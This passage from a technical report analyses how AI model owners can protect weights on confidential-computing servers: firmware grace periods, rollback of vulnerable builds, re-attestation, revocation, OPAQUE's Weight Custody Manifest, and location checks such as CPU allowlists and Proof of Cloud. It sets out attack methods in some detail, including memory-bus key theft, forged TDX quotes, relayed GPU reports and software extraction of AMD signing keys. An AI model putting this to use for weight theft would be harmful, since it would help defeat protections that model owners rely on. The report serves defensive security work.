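The grace period should therefore depend on what the flaw allows. If the host could use it to read the VM's memory or forge evidence, an owner of valuable weights has little reason to allow any delay. If the flaw only lets the host crash the VM, a delay of several weeks adds almost no risk, because the host can already switch the machine off. NVIDIA's change-control rules call for updated reference values before production keys are released, but they don't set a deadline for installing security fixes.

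An owner can also allow a grace period without meaning to. A broker that checks only a token's overall status accepts any old firmware that the verifier accepts, as with the "OutOfDate" CPU in the draft Azure token. Saved reference data can have the same effect. Intel's lists of good patch levels are valid for 30 days, so a verifier that saved a list on 1 March could treat old firmware as current until 31 March, even if Intel published a fix on 2 March. Fetching a new list for each key release avoids this.

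Refusing old firmware also doesn't protect weights that a VM already has. After the owner bans a vulnerable version, a dishonest operator can keep its VM running and attack it through the flaw, while an honest operator whose server crashes can't reload the model until it installs the update. To protect weights already in memory, the owner also needs a way to shut down running VMs.

### Bringing back an old build

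Suppose release 1 of the inference server has the request-reading bug and release 2 fixes it. The owner approves release 2 but leaves release 1 on the list, so that customers who haven't updated can keep working. An operator that saved the release 1 image can still start it on patched hardware, get the key, and use the bug to steal the weights. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the hardware generates new evidence for the old image.

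Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. They tell owners to remove a retired build's access to the key, and to take extra care if they retired it because of a security flaw.

Operators sometimes need to go back to an older version, for example when an update breaks the service. In its rules, NVIDIA tells them to "preserve rollback values", the measurements of earlier versions. An owner can keep these on file without leaving them in the active policy, and approve a return to an old build only if it has no known security flaw.

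A broker that accepts any image signed with the owner's key will accept every image the owner has ever signed, including old builds such as release 1. A policy that lists exact measurements is safer because the owner can delete an old build's entry.

C8s uses a signed list of approved program hashes, and software on each server checks this list before starting anything. An old copy of the list still has a valid signature, so if the host can supply one, the software must also reject any version below a set minimum.

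A policy that approves each register's values separately can also let an operator run combinations the owner hasn't tested. Two approved kernels and two approved sets of drivers allow four combinations, though the owner may have tested only two. Approving complete sets of measurements instead prevents this.

Using a new data key for each version of the model limits the damage from a forgotten entry. If only current builds can get the newest key, an old build can't unlock the newest weights.

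### After the weights are loaded

A model may stay in memory for weeks after the verifier's only check. Thijsman and colleagues divide what a confidential VM's evidence can cover into four levels: the hardware, its firmware, the guest's kernel and the remaining software. They write that the most basic evidence in use today covers mainly the hardware and firmware, and only as they were at launch, even though the VM later loads drivers and programs.

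An owner has several ways to deal with later changes.

| Control | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One check before key release | The wrong hardware or software at the start | Anything that happens later |
| Periodic re-attestation | A GPU in a different mode, newly banned firmware, recorded software changes | A break-in that leaves the measurements unchanged |
| Expiring permission | A machine that the owner has banned or that has lost contact | A guest that ignores the deadline |
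| Forced restart | Anything the current policy rejects, and intruders who exist only in memory | An intruder who returns through the same flaw |

Re-attestation is better at detecting changes to the machine than break-ins to its software. After an attacker takes over a VM, AMD's launch digest stays the same, and Intel's RTMRs may too. Re-attestation also helps only if a failed check triggers a response. Manifold Labs checks its machines about every 72 minutes and stops sending work to any that fail, but this doesn't erase the weights already loaded.

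The owner can put a time limit on the guest's permission to use the weights, but not on the decryption key, because the same 32 bytes will always decrypt the same file. The guest's measured software might contact the owner every hour with new evidence, and erase the weights if the owner refuses or doesn't reply. If the guest renews its permission at 12:00 and the owner revokes it at 12:05, the guest can keep using the weights until 13:00.

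Shorter periods reduce that delay but make the service more fragile. With ten-minute permissions, a fifteen-minute outage at the owner's end would stop every customer's model. Customers may also object to letting a supplier switch off a system in their own building.

Frequent renewal conflicts with the advice from Pattern Labs and Anthropic to keep the key service offline except when a model is loading. An owner could run a separate renewal service that stays online but holds no keys.

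The deadline also depends on a clock that the host can't set back. Even then, the host can pause the VM, and a paused VM can't erase the weights, so they stay in encrypted memory for as long as the machine has power. This gives an attacker more time to find a way to read them, although pausing doesn't itself reveal them.

Restarting the VM at fixed intervals clears its memory and makes it request the key again under the current policy. If eight B200s each hold 125 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model, loading them in parallel would take about 13 to 36 seconds at the encrypted transfer speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured. Starting the VM and reading the disk would add to this, but most services should still be able to tolerate a daily restart.

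A remote owner can't physically reset the machine, so they rely on the guest's software to shut itself down on schedule, which a compromised guest may not do. Routine restarts in the log can also hide restarts that an operator triggers to collect the model piece by piece.

### What revocation can do

When an owner revokes a build or a machine, the owner's broker refuses later requests for the key. NVIDIA's reference design includes an emergency shutdown of key release, and the operator must record who ordered it, why, and how the service may resume. In an acceptance test from NVIDIA's appendix on failure modes, the model provider disables a key, and the guest should then fail to decrypt the model the next time it starts.

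What this achieves depends on where the weights are at the time.

| State of the weights | Effect of revocation |
|---|---|
| Encrypted on disk, and no one else has the key | The operator can't load them |
| In a working VM that must renew its permission | The VM erases them by the next deadline |
| In a working VM that never contacts the owner again | None until the VM restarts |
| In a paused VM | They stay in memory until the VM resumes or loses power |
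| In a VM that an attacker controls | None that the owner can rely on |
| Already copied in plaintext | None |

Revocation can't retrieve plaintext weights or prove that a machine has erased them. A message from the guest confirming the erasure is only as reliable as the guest, and it doesn't rule out an earlier copy.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open standard that puts many of these rules in one signed file. Most confidential AI protects the customer's data, but OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that "WCM protects the model from the customer". The release is a developer preview that includes a specification, Python software and public tests.

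The manifest identifies the weights, the approved measurements of the serving software, and the hardware evidence required. Both the model's builder and the custodian that runs the key broker sign it, so neither can add a measurement alone. The broker must also be set in advance to accept only a specific manifest, because an attacker could write a different one and sign it with their own keys. This can also stop an operator from reusing an old manifest that still lists a flawed build.

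WCM's key exchange works much like Trustee's, but the standard also sets rules for what happens after the key is released. The guest has to renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop answering requests and wipe the key. Wiping the key doesn't remove weights the guest has already decrypted, so the owner also needs software that clears them from the VM and the GPUs. Siddique, who wrote the Agentic AI Foundation article, cautions that changing a status in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory is clear. He leaves it to the teams deploying WCM to connect the renewal rule to the serving software and a suitable clock.

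Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. OPAQUE also built its own software twice independently and got identical output across 5,948 files. That is useful evidence about the WCM software, but a model owner still has to run the same check on the inference server that will handle its weights.

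The public tests check much less than the runs on real hardware do. All 91 tests pass, with 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. They cover signatures on manifests, decisions to release a key, the rules for a running model, and how a model relates to versions derived from it. The CPU evidence is synthetic, with certificates that lead to made-up root keys, and the tests skip the GPU's cryptographic checks.

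The public example is also limited, because it runs the broker and the supposedly protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the placeholder for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The example and the tests show that the software follows its rules when given invented evidence. An owner would have to test it on the intended hardware to learn whether it rejects a forged GPU report.

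As of early December 2026, no company other than OPAQUE appears to have announced using WCM. The foundation's article isn't independent support, because Siddique works for OPAQUE and OPAQUE (2026) announced in July that it had joined the foundation. In August, OPAQUE (2026) named AMD and Intel among its collaborators on TRACE, but TRACE is a separate standard for recording what AI software ran and which policies it followed.

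WCM also competes with products built on Confidential Containers, the project behind Trustee. Fortanix (2026), a data-security company, announced in October that it was developing open-source plugins to connect its attestation and key-release services to that project. Fortanix lists NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Red Hat among the companies supporting secure AI adoption, but gives no evidence that they use the plugins. An owner that already runs Trustee could adopt WCM's two-signature policy and renewal rule without replacing its broker, but someone would first have to write the software to connect them to Trustee.

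## Stolen signing keys, relayed evidence and the location of the machine

Every check on an Intel quote depends on the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) staying inside the processor. Someone who copies that key can forge a quote on a laptop. The thief creates an attestation key, certifies it with the stolen PCK, and fills in whatever the model owner's policy requires, such as the approved VM's measurements, current version numbers and the broker's nonce. The thief also puts the hash of their own public key in REPORTDATA. All the verifier's checks pass, and the broker encrypts the weight key so that only the thief can read it.

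An attacker with one stolen key can sign quotes for any number of VMs that don't exist. The owner gets no warning, because a request to attest again produces another forged quote, and Intel can't revoke the PCK until somebody discovers the theft.

### Attacks on the memory bus

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that an attacker can steal a signing key using a device built from less than $1,000 of second-hand parts. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. It was the first to work on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. The researchers disclosed the attack in October 2025 and presented it as a paper and a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

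Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext while the encryption key is unchanged. An observer using the device can therefore recognise repeated values and match them to known ones without breaking the cipher. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel weakened the encryption to support a terabyte on servers.

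Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from an Intel server whose status was "UpToDate", the best rating Intel's verification gives. They could then sign TDX quotes for software that had no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one forged quote passed as UpToDate even though its measurements were nonsense. A broker that compared the measurements with expected values would have rejected that quote, but the forger could just as easily have entered those values.

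On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. Ciphertext hiding was on, but it restricts only the host's software, not a device on the memory bus. This attack exposed secrets inside the VM, while the one on Intel also exposed the key that signs the quotes, because Intel's signing programs keep their keys in main memory.

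Attackers may not need to forge anything to obtain a protected key. Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts, keeps a master key inside SGX programs on many machines. Chuang and colleagues read one machine's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key, without stealing Intel's signing keys. A key to model weights also passes through protected memory, though how easily an attacker could recover it depends on how the software uses it. None of the demonstrations copied a model's weights directly, and the method works best on data with few possible values.

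Two related attacks came out a few weeks earlier, both on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, also with less than $1,000 of equipment. Battering RAM uses a device that makes several addresses point to the same place in memory, then extracts secrets through these aliases. It creates them while the machine is running, so AMD's start-up check for aliases may not find them.

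### A forged CPU quote and a borrowed GPU report

The NVIDIA demonstration used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running packaged programs in TDX VMs. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's evidence and passed off a GPU report from another computer as their own. They did this with two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

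The GPU report was genuine, and NVIDIA's signing key had not leaked, but the report described a GPU in a different machine. The CPU quote was forged. A method of binding the two devices might detect a relayed GPU report when the CPU quote is genuine but miss it when the quote is forged.

| How the owner ties the GPU to the CPU | Borrowed GPU report, genuine CPU quote | Borrowed GPU report, forged CPU quote |
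|---|---|---|
| Both devices sign the same nonce | Accepted | Accepted |
| REPORTDATA contains a hash of the GPU's evidence | Accepted, if an impostor device passed the report to the guest | Accepted |
| The measured guest compares the report's key with the key on its GPU link | Rejected | Accepted |
| TDISP attaches the GPU, and the measured guest checks it | Rejected | Accepted |
| The broker encrypts the weight key to the GPU itself | The attacker can't read the key | The attacker can't read the key |

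The third and fourth methods would have stopped the borrowed report if the quote had been genuine, because an approved guest would have made the comparison. A forger can enter that guest's measurements in the quote without running the guest.

The last method doesn't depend on the CPU's signature, because only the GPU that signed the report could decrypt the key. It is close to the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketched, which NVIDIA's current GPUs don't support. The method would work only if the GPU did not return the decrypted weights to the host.

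Better binding alone wouldn't have protected a model owner against this attacker. With a stolen PCK, the attacker could attach its own H100 to an ordinary VM, switch the GPU to confidential mode and submit its genuine report. The weights would then leak from the VM's memory, as they do when the owner checks only the GPU. The only advantage of borrowing a report is that the attacker doesn't need a protected GPU of its own.

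### What "out of scope" means for a model owner

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned. Intel wrote that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). NVIDIA's threat model for its reference design also excludes physical attacks.

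Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption with microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. An owner should therefore assume that servers already in use will stay vulnerable until somebody replaces them.

The exclusion is reasonable for a large cloud data centre. The Ritual engineer says Google's sites have armed guards, biometric entry and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in a device, install it on a live server and retrieve the data without anyone reporting it. If the provider itself were caught stealing a customer's secrets, it would probably lose more business than it could gain from them.

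These defences are weaker against an employee who already has access to the servers, since the attack can take only minutes. In the essay, the engineer also warns that a government could secretly compel a provider to cooperate, but says parts of this argument are speculative. Still, a model owner that fears the government where its provider operates can't rely much on the provider's guards.

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is much harder to accept when the customer holds the machine, because the customer is the party that the model owner distrusts. A bank that wants the weights can open its own server, practise for months and ruin a few memory modules without anyone outside noticing. RAND's conditions for SL4 include a TEE that resists physical attacks, and the servers in these experiments don't meet that condition.

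Attestation is still useful when the server is in the bank's building. It can stop an intruder on the bank's network or an administrator who only has remote access. A regulated bank is also bound by its contract and could lose its licence if it stole the weights. An owner might reasonably accept those protections for a model that is a few months behind the best, but they are weak for weights that a competitor or a government would pay millions to steal.

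Services that rent machines from strangers have the least protection. Manifold Labs' Targon platform relies on TDX and accepts servers from anonymous providers, who, like the bank, can freely open their machines. After the 2025 attacks, several blockchain networks that used a similar approach stopped relying on attestation alone. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either added controls on who could join or already had them.

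### Lists of approved CPUs

A forger with a stolen PCK can't hide which machine the key came from. Intel's certificate for the key contains the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which identifies the machine, and changing the PPID would invalidate Intel's signature. An owner can list the PPIDs of machines in places it trusts and have its broker refuse every other machine. Most AMD reports contain a chip identifier that can be used the same way.

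With such a list, the thief can't use a key from a second-hand server and would need one from a listed machine, which should be guarded. Chuang and colleagues suggest this kind of list as a defence and note that several blockchain services are already building one.

An owner with a few servers can keep the list itself, but a cloud provider may have thousands and replace them often. Sakurai's system lets the organisation that manages the machines sign a certificate for each chip identifier. The verifier first checks the usual evidence, then confirms that the identifier in it matches the certificate. The certificate names the chip instead of its attestation key because the key changes with security updates.

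The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine, roughly a third more than ordinary verification. Sakurai's prototype also handles AMD processors and Arm's design for confidential VMs. The Arm tests ran on an emulator because no production hardware was available. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke that machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

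Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The statement uses a different identifier, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which also appears in the certificate that comes with the quote. The verifier accepts the ownership claim if the PIID in the statement matches the one in the certificate. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these statements.

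Anyone can sign such a statement, so the model owner has to decide whose signatures to accept. The signer may not be the owner named in the statement. A policy that checks for a trusted cloud provider's name but not who signed would accept a statement that an attacker wrote.

Old statements are another risk because the format has no way to revoke an individual one, and Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues advise using shorter periods and resetting the platform when it changes owner. The reset gives the machine a new PIID, so the old statements no longer match. If a company sold a server two years into the five-year period without resetting it, the server would still appear to belong to the company for another three years.

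Google already publishes a list of this kind, a public registry of its host machines. Its developer guide, *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, explains how to look up a PPID there to find the machine's zone and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the VM's project, zone and instance number in the TDX quote's MR_OWNER field, so an owner can check that the quote came from the VM it rented.

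The registry lookup and the MR_OWNER check stop different attacks. A forger with a stolen key can write any value in MR_OWNER, but the key's PPID won't be in Google's registry unless the key came from one of Google's machines. An attacker without a stolen key might send a genuine quote from another VM on Google's cloud, which would pass the registry lookup but fail the MR_OWNER check.

Before the registry, an owner could confirm that a VM ran Google's firmware but not that it ran in a Google data centre. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone could download the published firmware and run it on their own TDX server. Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain infrastructure, has added the registry lookup to its verification software to tell a Google data centre from "someone's basement". The registry covers only Google's machines, and Flashbots would prefer Intel's format because any hosting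 company can use it.

### Proof of Cloud

Proof of Cloud is the general term for evidence that a VM is running on hardware in a known provider's data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which ties the VM's evidence to a TPM in the provider's server. The provider signs a certificate for the TPM, and the verifier uses the certificate to identify the data centre.

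A TPM signature alongside the CPU's quote doesn't prove that both came from the same machine. An attacker could run the VM on a server at home and forward the TPM request to a machine in the cloud. Both answers would be genuine and contain the right nonce. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack, and it resembles pairing a CPU in one server with a GPU in another.

DCEA prevents it by linking the two sets of evidence. On a server whose host software the verifier doesn't trust, the process works as follows:

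1. As the server starts, Intel's measured-launch hardware records the hypervisor and the virtual TPM's software in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match an approved state. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its quote.
4. The verifier traces the physical TPM's certificate to the provider and checks that the key hashes match. It also compares the start-up measurements in the TPM's evidence with those in the quote.

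If the attacker substitutes a TPM statement from another server, the statement will be signed with the wrong key, or its measurements won't match the VM's. The attacker could try changing the cloud server's hypervisor to help with the relay, but that would change the recorded measurements and disable the signing key. The provider's certificate identifies the particular TPM. Measurements alone wouldn't identify a machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same values.

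Rezabek and colleagues proved that an accepted result means the VM and the TPM are on one machine. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the CPU's signature, but TEE.fail showed that forgery is possible. An attacker with a stolen PCK might obtain a genuine TPM statement from a rented cloud server, then forge a quote with the matching key hash and measurements. The quote's PPID would still point to the machine the key was stolen from, so an owner using DCEA should also check the PPID against a list of the provider's CPUs.

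| Attack | CPU list alone | DCEA alone |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker runs a genuine VM at home and relays TPM answers from the cloud | Stops it | Stops it |
| The attacker forges a quote with a key from an unlisted machine | Stops it | May miss it |
| A dishonest administrator changes the hypervisor on a listed server | Misses it | Detects it, if the server's start-up is measured |
| An employee of the provider attaches a device to a listed server's memory | Misses it | Misses it |

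The model owner has to trust the makers of the CPU and the TPM, and has to trust the provider to guard its servers and certify only TPMs that are inside them. If the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, the owner also has to trust it to operate them honestly. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral third party with no interest in the secrets. That is plausible for a cloud company hosting a bank's server, but less so for one that develops AI models competing with the owner's.

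Sakurai objects that a TPM gives attackers another component to target and is slow. A physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds to sign, and a virtual one about 300. The delay hardly matters for key release, since loading the weights takes much longer. DCEA's reliance on Intel's RTMRs is a bigger obstacle. AMD's report lacks them, so the prototype runs only on Intel machines.

Proof of Cloud endorsements also go out of date. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an approved server and keep using its endorsement elsewhere until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. They think Intel's simpler ownership statements may be enough for a customer that has a contract with its cloud provider, but recommend DCEA's extra checks where the parties don't trust one another.

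The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of cloud hardware and has planned three levels of checking. The Ritual engineer found only the first in use, in which people witness that a provider has a particular machine. The other two would use TPM evidence and continuous monitoring. Sending a witness to every server would be impractical for a large cloud, but it might suit a model owner with twenty servers.

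### Keys stolen through software

Lists and location checks work best if attackers need physical access to steal a key. Attackers don't need it on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives its report-signing keys.

AMD designed these keys so that someone who breaks old firmware can't calculate the key for a newer version. But an attacker who has the root secret can calculate the key for every version and forge a report showing any of them, so requiring the latest firmware doesn't protect the owner from this attacker.

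The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its stored firmware. The threat model for confidential computing already includes a hostile operator with both. An intruder or dishonest administrator could therefore steal the key from a server in a well-guarded cloud data centre without going near it. The forged reports would contain the identifier of a chip on the approved list.

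Shen and Qin reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the rest in April, and AMD published a security notice in May. They tested one model of Milan processor and haven't shown that the attack works on later generations. AMD's certificates identify the processor generation, so an owner of valuable weights can refuse Milan machines.

### Servers in the customer's building

None of these location checks is enough when a bank distrusts the model owner's cloud and keeps the server itself. The owner could add the bank's CPUs to its list, which would prevent a stranger from using forged quotes from other machines, but the bank would still have physical access to the listed CPUs and could steal their keys.

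Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for servers on a customer's premises if the hardware were in a tamper-evident case that recorded intrusions. They haven't built such a system. The authority would have to inspect the case, and the weights' owner would need a way to stop releasing keys as soon as the case detected tampering. If the case only showed damage at the next inspection, the weights might already have been stolen.

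A more practical choice is to put the server in a data centre that neither party controls. The bank could still choose the country and the hosting company, and the hosting company could sign an ownership statement for each Intel machine. However, the bank could not keep the hardware in its own building, and some customers want on-premises AI precisely so that they can. If the bank insists on keeping the server, the model's owner has to decide whether the contract and the bank's reputation are enough protection for that model.
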